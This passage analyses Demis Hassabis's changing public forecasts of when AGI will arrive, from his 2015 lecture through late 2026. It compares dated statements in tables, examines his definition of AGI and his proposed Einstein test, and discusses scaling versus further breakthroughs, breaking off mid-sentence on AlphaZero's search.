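The remaining possibility is that Hassabis did think in 2015 that AGI was many decades away and later shortened his forecast. Plenty of new evidence could have persuaded him, such as AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol four months after the lecture, which according to Hodson came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. The more hopeful tone of the 2018 profile fits a shorter forecast, although an AI system could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize without having every human mental ability.

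AlphaGo is an imperfect explanation because Hassabis already knew the program was strong when he gave the lecture. It had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in private in October 2015. The win over Lee was more impressive, but it confirmed progress he had already seen.

He is much less likely to have begun with a forecast of 2030, postponed it by 15 years or more before the lecture, and then brought it forward again. DeepMind's results between 2010 and 2015 were encouraging, and he has not described any setback that made him more pessimistic. If he changed his mind, he probably started with a long or uncertain forecast, and the 20-year roadmap was a research plan.

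A change of mind fits everything Hassabis is known to have said about timing in the 2010s, and it doesn't require him to have misled anyone. But it contradicts his later claim that his forecast has hardly moved. Public caution is compatible with that claim, though the evidence that he was being cautious comes mostly from Legg's views and DeepMind's general habits. Hassabis's own words therefore give somewhat more support to a change of mind.

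## Forecasts from 2022 to 2026: from "within a decade" to two or three years

By May 2023 Hassabis had stopped describing human-level AI as "many decades away" and was saying it might be only a few years off. Most of his forecasts since then have put it around 2030, which fits the 20-year project he says DeepMind's founders had in mind. But his estimates of the time remaining haven't shrunk steadily. He said three to five years in January 2025, five to ten in December 2025, and two to three in October 2026.

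### From 2022 to the end of 2025

In Fridman's 2022 interview, Hassabis hoped AI would help physicists build instruments to test whether information is the basic unit of the universe. He imagined them doing this "many decades from now", almost the same phrase he had used about a different subject in his 2015 lecture. Such instruments could arrive long after AGI, so the 2022 remark is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

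He was more specific at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 2 May 2023. He expected "very capable, very general systems" in the next few years and saw no reason for progress to slow down. Bove quoted him as saying, "I think we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away." The headline gave the shorter estimate and left out the decade. Hassabis spoke five months after the release of ChatGPT and twelve days after Google announced that he would run its merged AI unit.

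In February 2024, Patel asked Hassabis for a date and mentioned Legg's 2028. Hassabis declined to give "specific numbers", because surprises from human ingenuity could move the date. He said the 20-year project was on track, joked that such projects usually stay 20 years away, and added that he wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". This is a weak commitment, since a person might say it about something he thought had a one in four chance. "AGI-like" is also looser than "AGI". His answer implies two dates: 2030, if the project was on track, and some time before 2034. He said much the same to Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast that August.

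His forecast was shorter in January 2025. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, he first said AGI was "probably a handful of years away" and listed what the models still lacked, including long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. Kantrowitz then suggested "a couple years", and Hassabis replied that it was probably three to five. The lower figure in the question may have pulled his answer down.

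Two months later, in March, he gave journalists in London a longer range, which CNBC reported under the headline *Human-level AI will be here in 5 to 10 years, DeepMind CEO says* (2025). His shortest estimate was now five years, which had been his longest in January, and no known statement of his explains the change.

In another interview in July 2025, Fridman brought up Hassabis's estimate of AGI by 2030. Hassabis gave it a 50% chance "in the next five years, so by 2030 let's say", and added that his standard for AGI was high. This is the clearest of his forecasts, although no single outcome could prove a 50% forecast wrong.

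In December 2025 Hassabis went back to a range. At a summit in San Francisco he said that AGI was "quite close" and then "like 5 to 10 years away", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. Google was doing unusually well at the time, having just released Gemini 3, and OpenAI had declared a "code red" in response.

### The forecasts of 2026

Hassabis's forecasts also varied in early 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* gave his timeline for that period as three to five years, but Kanchwala notes that other outlets quoted longer ones from Davos in January and a summit in India in February.

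In April, Stebbings said some prominent people expected AGI as early as 2026 or 2027. Hassabis said he had a probability distribution rather than a date, and there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to the transcript on Versolexis. In May he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO*, that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible.

His forecasts from the next three months come from second-hand reports. In October the Shanghai news site The Paper reviewed his forecasts for the year and reported that at Stanford in June he had said AGI was three to five years away, give or take a year at most. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, in the newsletter The AI Corner, took the range in its title from an interview he gave to the news company Semafor in the summer. In August, after he had become chair of Google DeepMind, he discussed AI on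 stage with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The AI Corner summarised his view as roughly 50% odds of AGI by 2030.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine published its profile of Hassabis in October. Kanchwala and The Paper both give his new forecast for AGI as two to three years, but they rely on the same article. The Paper still called him DeepMind's chief executive more than two months after he left the job.

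The table counts "a few years" as three and adds each horizon to the month in which Hassabis spoke.

| Date | Source | Wording | Horizon | Implied date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Fridman | "Many decades from now", for new instruments in physics | None for AGI | None |
| May 2023 | Bove | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | 3–10 years | 2026–2033 |
| February 2024 | Patel | Not surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade; project "on track" | Up to 10 years | By 2034, or 2030 if on track |
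| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | "Probably three to five years" | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 |
| March 2025 | CNBC | Five to ten years | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| July 2025 | Fridman | 50% chance by 2030 | 5 years | 2030, as an even chance |
| December 2025 | Axios | "5 to 10 years away" | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Versolexis | "Very good chance" within five years | Up to 5 years | By 2031 |
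| May 2026 | Axios | Around 2030, with 2029 possible | 3–4 years | 2029–2030 |
| June 2026 | The Paper | Three to five years, give or take one | 3–5 years | 2029–2031, or 2028–2032 with the margin |
| July 2026 | The AI Corner | Two to five years | 2–5 years | 2028–2031 |
| August 2026 | The AI Corner | About 50% by 2030 | 4 years | 2030, as an even chance |
| October 2026 | Kanchwala | Two to three years | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |

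The size of the change depends heavily on the starting point. The midpoint of his range was mid-2033 in December 2025 and April 2029 in October 2026, so it moved more than four years earlier in ten months. But in January 2025 the midpoint was January 2029, so measured from then, it moved three months later in almost two years.

A forecast of three to five years made in January 2025 would have become about one and a quarter to three and a quarter years by October 2026, and Hassabis's two to three years falls inside that range. His two ranges of five to ten years don't fit a fixed date. Without them, his forecasts since the start of 2025 would look fairly steady.

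### Whether "50% by 2030" agrees with "5 to 10 years"

A forecast of "50% by 2030" means that the speaker thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as later. A range such as "5 to 10 years" gives no probability, so the speaker may be almost certain that AGI will arrive in those years, or may think them only somewhat more likely than others.

If Hassabis meant in December 2025 that AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years, he was giving that range a chance of more than 50%. That leaves less than 50% for all other dates, including everything before December 2030. But in July he had given a 50% chance to the years up to 2030, so on this reading the two forecasts conflict slightly. The conflict is larger if he was confident in the range. If he gave it an 80% chance, for example, the chance of AGI arriving sooner could be at most 20%.

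A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and that there is a 50% chance of it within five years. Then:

chance of AGI within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/5)

The formula gives a 50% chance of AGI within five years and 75% within ten, which leaves only 25% for the second five years. Someone who held this view and said "5 to 10 years" would be leaving out the first five years, when AGI is twice as likely to arrive. Hassabis may well believe that the yearly chance will rise as the technology improves, but the same difficulty would remain, because half of the probability would still have to come before 2030.

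The statements are consistent if Hassabis used "5 to 10 years" loosely, to mean around 2030 or perhaps somewhat later. People often speak loosely on stage, and he put "like" before the numbers. Or he may have become less optimistic. In July he thought the odds were even on whether AGI needed new ideas, but in December he guessed that it would need one or two big breakthroughs. If he took that guess seriously, he would have expected AGI to arrive later.

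"A very good chance" is vaguer still. If it means 80%, Hassabis was much more confident in April 2026 than in July 2025. But people also use the phrase for odds only a little better than even, in which case his forecast had hardly changed. The August figure supports the lower reading. If the yearly chance stays the same, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 becomes about 55% by August 2031, well below 80%.

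### The claim that the forecast had "not really" changed

After Hassabis gave Stebbings his five-year figure in April 2026, Stebbings asked whether AGI was closer than he had expected and whether his estimate had changed over time. "Not really," Hassabis replied. He said Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive, which were still online. The founders had extrapolated from trends in computing power and algorithms, he said, and "we predicted it would take around 20 years".

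The dates support Hassabis's account of the plan. Twenty years from DeepMind's founding in 2010 is 2030, and five years from April 2026 is April 2031. Legg's posts put AGI between 2025 and 2028, slightly earlier than Hassabis remembers. Legg had reached his view years before he met Hassabis, so the claim that they shared it, implied by Hassabis's "we", depends on Hassabis's memory.

His public statement in 2015, "many decades away," doesn't fit his claim at all. It meant 2045 at the earliest, and by April 2026 he was giving a date at least 14 years sooner. To keep his claim, he would have to say that the 2015 statement wasn't his real forecast. He has not said so, and Stebbings didn't ask him about it.

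The claim is also hard to reconcile with his answer when Stebbings asked, in the same interview, where AI was behind his expectations. He said that in most areas it was ahead. His examples were video generators and Genie, a DeepMind system that creates virtual worlds a user can move around in, and he said these would have amazed him five or ten years earlier. If most of the work has gone faster than he expected, his date for finishing it should have moved closer, unless the remaining parts have proved harder. He did name a large missing part, continual learning, since the systems can't learn much more after their training ends. That could explain why his date hasn't moved, although he didn't make that connection himself.

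Both the question and his answer, "Not really", were casual, and he may have been thinking only of the few years before. Even over those years, the answer doesn't match his forecasts well, because four months earlier he had given a range of five to ten years, which started about where his new range ended.

### The "foothills of the singularity"

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity, which gave the 2010 Singularity Summit its name, is the sudden rise of superhuman machines. Hassabis repeated the phrase at Stanford in June, saying in the conversation McDowell published that people would realise "ten years from now" that they had been standing in those foothills.

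The remark contains no date for AGI, although it sounds like a new and much bolder forecast. The ten years refer to when people will look back, and by 2036 AGI would have existed for several years if it arrived around 2030. Hassabis also told Stebbings that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". If he expects AGI in 2030 and a decade of upheaval afterwards, he could easily describe 2026 as the foothills without having changed his forecast.

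Hassabis told Axios a week after the conference that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he had chosen the phrase because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He said his economist friends were still not taking AGI seriously enough. In the same conversation he gave a date of about 2030 for AGI, which is much more informative about his forecast than the phrase.

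In 2026 Hassabis used a term from science fiction to alarm people who seemed too calm. His language had the opposite effect in 2015, when he answered Stephen Hawking's warning about AI by cautioning against science-fiction scenarios. His admission to Axios shows that he sometimes chooses words about the future for their effect on an audience, which makes it a little more plausible that he also did so in 2015. It doesn't show that he misstated a date on either occasion.

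### The October 2026 revision

In October Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer". This contradicts "not really" unless all the updating happened after April. The table gives some support for that, since his near date moved from 2029 in May to 2028 in July. But his August forecast of 50% by 2030 is no closer than the one he gave Fridman a year earlier.

Most of the change was at the far end of the range. The October profile came four months after the Stanford conversation, so if his expected dates had stayed the same, his forecast of three to five years would have become roughly two years and eight months to four years and eight months. He gave two and three years instead, making his earliest date eight months earlier and his latest date 20 months earlier. He seems to have become more confident that AGI will arrive before the 2030s, rather than deciding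 that it could arrive much sooner than he had thought.

The August figure suggests the same thing. If there is an even chance of AGI within four years and the yearly chance stays the same, the chance within three years is about 40%, so AGI would be more likely to come after those three years than during them. Hassabis would have had to become noticeably more confident between August and October to expect AGI in two to three years, if the newsletter and the newspapers reported him accurately.

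He had already given technical reasons for his growing confidence. In May he told Axios that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were "really happening now", and that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path. He also described "soft self-improvement", in which AI doesn't yet improve itself unaided but coding agents make the engineers who build it much more productive. This is a good reason for a shorter forecast, and one that other people can check. If the productivity gains continue, each generation of AI should shorten the work on the next, so a forecaster who had assumed a constant pace would need to bring his date forward.

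The Paper offers a weaker reason, that Hassabis's revision rests partly on Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. In February, Isomorphic reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug molecules attach to proteins in the hardest cases. It raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. None of this is strong evidence about AGI. The funding reflects the returns investors expect, and software that designs drugs may be as limited to its field as Deep Blue was to chess. The Paper doesn't quote Hassabis making the connection, so it may be the reporter's inference.

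Hassabis still had commercial reasons to give a near date. He was Alphabet's chief scientist, Isomorphic needed investors, and Google had been losing senior researchers to rivals. But he was no longer responsible for Gemini, and the magazine had its own reason to publish in October, because it was about to give him an award as a technology innovator.

If commercial motives explained Hassabis's forecasts, he would be expected to give shorter ones to investors and recruits than to the general press. His record since late 2025 doesn't follow that pattern. In San Francisco in December, he forecast five to ten years to an audience that included technology executives, although a nearer date could have helped Google make the most of Gemini 3. He said five years or less on Stebbings's investment podcast and three to five years to Stanford students, who included possible recruits, but he gave his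 shortest forecast to newspaper readers.

A critic could reply that a distant date also suited Google in December. Hassabis had told Fridman that he liked it "when the terrain gets harder", because hard research is what DeepMind does best. If AGI still needs new inventions, a company with a large research staff has an advantage over rivals that mainly build bigger models. The reply is reasonable, but it means that commercial interest could explain either a near or a distant date. Technical progress more easily explains the order of his forecasts from April onwards, although the reversals of 2025 remain unexplained.

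### Forecasters with no stake in Google

People with nothing to gain from Google shortened their forecasts in 2023, at about the same time as Hassabis, as one would expect if new evidence had changed his mind.

Opinion among researchers had begun to soften earlier. In a February 2022 interview excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, Legg told Hannah Fry that ten or twelve years before, others in the field had treated AGI as "lunatic fringe" and would roll their eyes and walk away. He said fewer of them did so every year. This was his impression, and his own forecast was well known, so researchers may have become more polite without expecting AGI any sooner.

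Surveys give a better measure. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by about 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the combined answers of 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

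Forecasts also shortened on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build up a record of their accuracy. In 2020 they expected the first general AI system in roughly 50 years. By early 2025 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's review of expert forecasts, *Shortening AGI timelines* (2025).

On 1 May 2023, the day before Hassabis spoke at the *Wall Street Journal* conference, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, announced that he had left Google. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Later that week he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Having left the company, he was warning about the technology rather than selling it. Because three such different groups all moved in the same direction,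 evidence is a good explanation for Hassabis's short forecast in May 2023, even though it also came at a convenient time for Google.

The dates are harder to compare. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, including physical work, and about cost as well as ability, so their target is more difficult than Hassabis's AGI, which covers only mental abilities. Metaculus also required a robot that could assemble a model car. Some of the surveyed researchers work for Google or its rivals, so they are not fully independent. In July 2025, Hassabis gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. With those reservations, his date was within a year of the Metaculus date and 17 years earlier than the researchers' date.

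Nearly everyone whose earlier views are on record once expected human-level AI in or near the second half of the century, and later moved the date earlier. Hassabis did the same if he meant it when he said in 2015 that AGI was "many decades away". If he in fact expected AGI by 2030 all along, he and Legg were among the very few who had no need to change their forecasts.

Other company leaders are less useful for comparison because they have similar incentives. Kanchwala points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Hassabis gave the same forecast of two to three years 21 months later, which meant late 2028 or 2029, whereas Amodei's had meant 2027 or the start of 2028. Kanchwala adds that their definitions differ and that giving the same number doesn't make them right.

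The survey and Metaculus figures end in early 2025, before most of the forecasts in the table. They support the view that Hassabis shortened his forecast in 2023 because of evidence, but they can't show whether independent forecasters also shortened theirs in 2026, when he did so again.

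## The definition of AGI and the tests he proposes

Comparing Hassabis's forecasts makes sense only if he means the same thing by AGI each time. Suppose an AI system scores 50% on a broad test of mental tasks in 2026 and gains ten percentage points a year. Someone who counts 70% as AGI will forecast 2028, and someone who requires 90% will forecast 2030, even though they agree about the pace of progress.

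A forecaster can also become more or less optimistic without changing the predicted date. One who keeps saying 2030 but lowers the pass mark for AGI from 90% to 70% now expects less progress by then, while one who raises the pass mark expects more.

In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that DeepMind's definition of AGI had been "really consistent all the way through", and that others had weakened theirs, sometimes to raise money. He repeated the claim to Stebbings a year later.

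### From a general learner to the whole human mind

According to Bell, Hassabis described AGI at the British Museum in 2015 as "the idea of a general learning system". He contrasted it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one task, such as driving a car or running Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Deep Blue was narrow in this sense, since nothing in its code would have helped it play noughts and crosses.

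By 2025 Hassabis was defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He told Stebbings, according to the transcript on Versolexis, that he uses the brain as the standard because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. The Paper gave the same definition in October 2026.

The 2015 wording concerns how a system gets its abilities, while the later wording concerns which abilities it must have. A program that could slowly learn any task to a mediocre standard would be a general learner but would fall far short of the human mind. Learning is one of the mind's capabilities, so the later definition keeps the old requirement and adds others. Hassabis still stressed learning in early 2026, when he told Kantrowitz, "When we say general, we mean general learning," according to the text CMSWire published.

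The change is smaller than it looks, because his 2015 forecast was for "human-level, general" AI, and "human-level" already set a standard of performance. He didn't say which humans he meant, and his later remarks don't make it clear. At a technology conference in September 2025, he said a general intelligence should perform "across the board at the PhD level", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). Nobody has PhD-level ability in every subject. In the same interview he asked for a discovery on the level of Einstein's, which very few people with PhDs could make. Legg's "minimal AGI", which can do what most people typically do, is a much lower standard than either.

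### Jagged intelligence

Hassabis also expects an AGI to be consistent. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that it should behave robustly "across the board for all cognitive tasks" (quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they excel at some tasks and fail at easy ones. The term probably isn't his own, because he told Fry that "sometimes people call it" that, four months before he told Stebbings that he sometimes used it.

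In the conversation with Fry, which Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, but chatbots still made trivial mistakes in logic and couldn't play a decent game of chess. Some of these faults arise because software splits text into chunks called tokens before the model processes it. A token often contains several letters, so a model asked to count the letters in a word may not receive each letter separately. Hassabis thought engineers could fix such faults one by one and then see what remained.

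Hassabis's demand for consistency follows from his definition. If an AGI must have all the mind's capabilities, a system that fails at school arithmetic doesn't qualify, however good it is at Olympiad problems. He had less reason to make this demand in 2015, when no program did enough things well for its gaps to be surprising.

### The demand for invention

Hassabis's other requirement is that an AGI should invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He told Kantrowitz that he "always had" this as a benchmark. The 2015 lecture doesn't clearly support that claim. In it, he said that machines were a long way from being "truly creative" and that humans had "aesthetic judgement", but Bell doesn't report him saying that AGI would need either.

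He gave his reasons to Fridman in July 2025. He said that choosing the right question is the hardest part of science and separates great scientists from good ones. A good conjecture divides the possible explanations roughly in half, so researchers learn something whether it proves true or false. It must also be testable with existing technology. He doubted that a simple search built on top of a model could produce such conjectures.

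Both requirements had appeared in DeepMind's written material by September 2026, when Hassabis, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that they used the usual definition in their opening essay and said current systems still failed at some basic tasks. "We expect those gaps to be closed soon," they wrote. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), on the French site Developpez, reports that they also acknowledged a lack of consistency and creativity in these systems.

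Hassabis's claim is therefore fair for the basic definition, since he has contrasted general with narrow AI and compared machines with the human mind for at least a decade. The claim is doubtful for invention. He may have had invention in mind all along, but he doesn't seem to have publicly made it a condition of AGI in 2015.

Hassabis's stated requirements for AGI have become stricter while his predicted date has moved from "many decades away" to around 2030, so a looser definition can't explain the earlier date. If he did add invention to those requirements after 2015, he has become even more optimistic than the dates alone suggest.

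### The "Levels of AGI" paper

Hassabis said "we" have always been consistent, but his colleagues have used other definitions. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, argues against treating AGI as a single threshold. It grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. An "emerging" AGI matches or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

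The paper put ChatGPT at the emerging level, so by its definition a weak form of AGI already existed in 2023. It rated a general system by the level it reached in most tasks, so a few failures would not lower its rating, whereas Hassabis says an AGI shouldn't have such holes. His requirement for invention on Einstein's level would put AGI at the virtuoso level or above. He was not one of the paper's authors, and colleagues can disagree, but DeepMind as a company has not had one fixed definition.

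By September 2026, whether AGI had arrived depended on the definition used. Cheng (2026), in the Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era on 3 September while launching GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was asked how many years away AGI was and said he thought it was here now. He added that there was no chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves. According to Constantin, Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved.

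OpenAI, Nvidia and Hassabis all had commercial reasons for their positions. A loose definition of AGI helps OpenAI and Nvidia market it as already achieved. Hassabis's strict definition made a rival's announcement look premature when Google's flagship model was late. But he was already insisting on a strict definition in 2025, so he didn't invent it in response to OpenAI.

### The tests he described to Fridman

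Fridman asked how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. Hassabis suggested testing whether the system performs consistently across tens of thousands of mental tasks that people can do. Developers could also let a few hundred leading experts, people of the mathematician Terence Tao's standing in their own fields, use it for a month or two. If they found no obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general.

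Hassabis didn't give a pass mark for the tasks. A system that succeeded at 99.9% of 20,000 tasks would still fail 20, and any person would fail far more. The term "obvious flaw" is also vague. Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's abilities for granted and focus on a weakness, although people also have weaknesses. Fridman wondered whether a single astonishing result would be more convincing.

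Hassabis said he would look for "lighthouse moments" like move 37, which introduced a new strategy to Go in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. For AGI he wanted something more inventive, such as a new hypothesis about physics or a new game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go. He would expect a true AGI to manage several such feats in different fields.

A new game would be hard to judge. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years and were still learning from AlphaGo in 2016, so a few months of play might not show whether another game was as deep. Hassabis was more hopeful about checking a scientific discovery. He compared it to hearing Kasparov explain a brilliant chess move. Hassabis might not have found the move himself, but he could understand afterwards why it worked.

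### The Einstein test and its cut-off year

To test for scientific invention, Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew before Einstein developed special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915), then seeing whether it could make those discoveries itself. By 2026 people were calling this the Einstein test, and its details had changed several times.

| Date | Source | Knowledge up to | Theory to rediscover |
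|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | Einstein's time, no year given | Relativity |
| April 2025 | Perrigo | "The 1900s", no exact year | General relativity |
| July 2025 | Fridman | 1900 | Special and general relativity |
| September 2025 | The Singju Post | 1901 | Special relativity |
| February 2026 | The Asia Business Daily | 1911 | General relativity |
| February 2026, reported in October | Cheng | 1901 | Einstein's work of 1905 |
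| October 2026 | Kanchwala | 1911 | General relativity |

The two accounts of what Hassabis said in February 2026 conflict. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO: "AGI Must Surpass Human Intelligence"* (2026) is more reliable because it quotes him directly and appeared that month. Cheng paraphrased him eight months later and included Einstein's other work of 1905, such as his explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hassabis may, however, have described the test both ways. Kanchwala doesn't say when Hassabis proposed the 1911 version, so the October report may repeat the one from February.

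The cut-off year greatly affects how hard the test is. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and Hermann Minkowski's description of space and time as a single four-dimensional whole. Einstein had also published his idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A system with a cut-off of 1900 would have to work all of this out by itself before it could reach general relativity. The version Hassabis gave Fridman is therefore by far the hardest.

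He has also changed what passing the test would mean. He told Fridman that he wanted several feats of invention as well as consistency. In September 2025 he said success would mean that "perhaps we're nearing an AGI". The Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying that success would be AGI. Taken literally, that quote means a system that derived general relativity would qualify even if it failed at school arithmetic. But in the same report he complains that current systems get simple mathematics wrong, and his words may have been translated twice, so he probably hadn't dropped the demand for consistency.

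The test would be difficult to run. Current models were trained on texts about relativity, so researchers would have to train a new one from scratch on texts from before 1911. Far less writing survives from that period than modern models are trained on, so a failure might be due to a shortage of data rather than a lack of imagination. The wording of the question also matters, because suggesting that the model think about moving clocks would give away part of the answer.

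### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AI would "soon" be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. He said this wouldn't be enough for AGI, because the test was whether a system could come up with conjectures as interesting as those. His prediction came true in November 2026 with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

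Another result that month concerned matrix multiplication, a calculation on grids of numbers that computers perform constantly. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* grids, so doubling *n* increases the work eightfold. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that increases it only sevenfold. Later methods, mostly too cumbersome for practical use, reduced the factor to about 5.2 for very large grids.

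In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for better programs, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications instead of the 49 in Strassen's method. Hassabis mentioned faster matrix multiplication to Fridman as an example of the incremental improvements that AI was good at when given a precise goal. He said no system had unequivocally shown that it could make big leaps.

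On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). An exponent of 9/4 means that doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would multiply the work by 4. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The November paper added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, along with a formal version of the exponent result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

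This goes well beyond the incremental progress Hassabis described. AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication in a small case, while the new proof establishes how far such savings can go. Finding an answer that many experts didn't expect also takes some invention. But mathematicians had been trying to find the exponent for decades, just as they had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result shows that AI can choose a question that specialists would find worth studying.

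The results bear on the mathematical part of Hassabis's task test and expert test. They don't show whether the same systems still make simple mistakes elsewhere, and they don't address the tests of inventing a game and rediscovering relativity. A new theory of physics also has to be checked differently from a proof, because logic alone can't establish that the theory describes the world.

Nineteen months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Hassabis had already said that solving even a Millennium Prize problem would not be enough to demonstrate AGI, so he didn't invent that condition to dismiss the result.

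Zahavy (2026), a colleague of Hassabis at Google DeepMind, also defended the distinction between proving and conjecturing before the autumn results, though his support is not independent. In *LLMs can't jump*, he used general relativity as a case study to argue that AI was quickly mastering formal proof but lacked a mechanism for producing new explanations. He drew on a letter in which Einstein described an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction. The proofs of autumn 2026 fit his claim about deduction but don't test his claim about the jump.

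## Scaling and the "one or two more breakthroughs"

Hassabis has said repeatedly that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs as well as bigger models. Whether it does matters for his predicted dates, because a company can plan when to build a larger data centre but not when its researchers will make a breakthrough.

The strong scaling hypothesis, that more computing power and data will be enough for AGI, draws on a regularity called a scaling law. When developers train a series of larger and larger language models, the prediction error usually follows a curve of roughly this form:

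error = floor + *A* ÷ *C*^α

*C* is the computing power that goes into training, and researchers choose *A* and α to fit their results. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict every next word. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left.

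Supporters of the strong hypothesis expect abilities such as planning and invention to appear as the error falls. Others think some abilities need a new method, however low the error gets. For example, a model whose weights are fixed after training can't keep learning, and making it larger wouldn't change that.

### From brain-inspired games to large models

Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind's founders had chosen reinforcement learning, search and deep learning because they could scale and needed little hand-coded knowledge. The expert systems of the 1990s had depended on handwritten rules, which proved wrong or too rigid. Legg, meanwhile, was comparing trends in computing power with rough counts of the brain's neurons and connections. By this account, the founders always believed in scale but expected to scale different algorithms.

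DeepMind took some of its ideas from neuroscience. DQN, its Atari system, stored its past experiences of a game and trained on them again, much as the brain seems to replay events during sleep. Hassabis gave this account years later, but it matches what he said at the time. In 2010 he proposed programming the brain's general methods, and in January 2015 he said reinforcement learning was as important as deep learning.

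Other researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It uses a mechanism called attention to identify which words in a passage matter most for interpreting each word. Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind had built earlier systems with attention, but that the transformer was more elegant and more general. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of his December 2025 interview, reports that DeepMind moved resources into scaling once scaling showed results. "If you're a true scientist, you can't get too dogmatic," he said.

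### The February 2024 position

When Patel asked what the strong scaling hypothesis got right and wrong, Hassabis called it "an empirical question". He said nobody knew whether progress would level off or hit a wall, so DeepMind should push scaling as hard as possible and find out. He thought large models were necessary for AGI but "probably" not sufficient. DeepMind was putting about half its effort into scaling and half into inventing the next architectures and algorithms, and he said his loose bet was that "you need both".

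The two halves of the effort overlap. Hassabis said that a new invention is useful only if it works at scale, and that some of the most valuable ideas fail in small experiments but succeed in large ones. Researchers therefore need a lot of computing power to test new ideas, and an outsider can't easily tell which half a given experiment belongs to.

He also admitted that large models had surprised him. More than five years earlier, he said, he would have expected a system to need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to the brain, to learn concepts and abstractions. Language models seemed to have learned them implicitly, but he thought explicit, neatly defined concepts might still require a breakthrough.

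Language models had also learned more about the physical world from text than he expected. He suggested this was because human raters, who know the world first-hand, score the models' answers during training, and because language may contain more information about reality than linguists had assumed.

Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why a system couldn't reach AGI by reinforcement learning alone, starting with no human knowledge, and some of his colleagues were working on that. But he thought it would be much quicker to start with a model that had already been trained on the web, then add planning and search.

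### How search on top of a language model works

The plan Hassabis described to Patel borrows from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which it repeats many times before each move:

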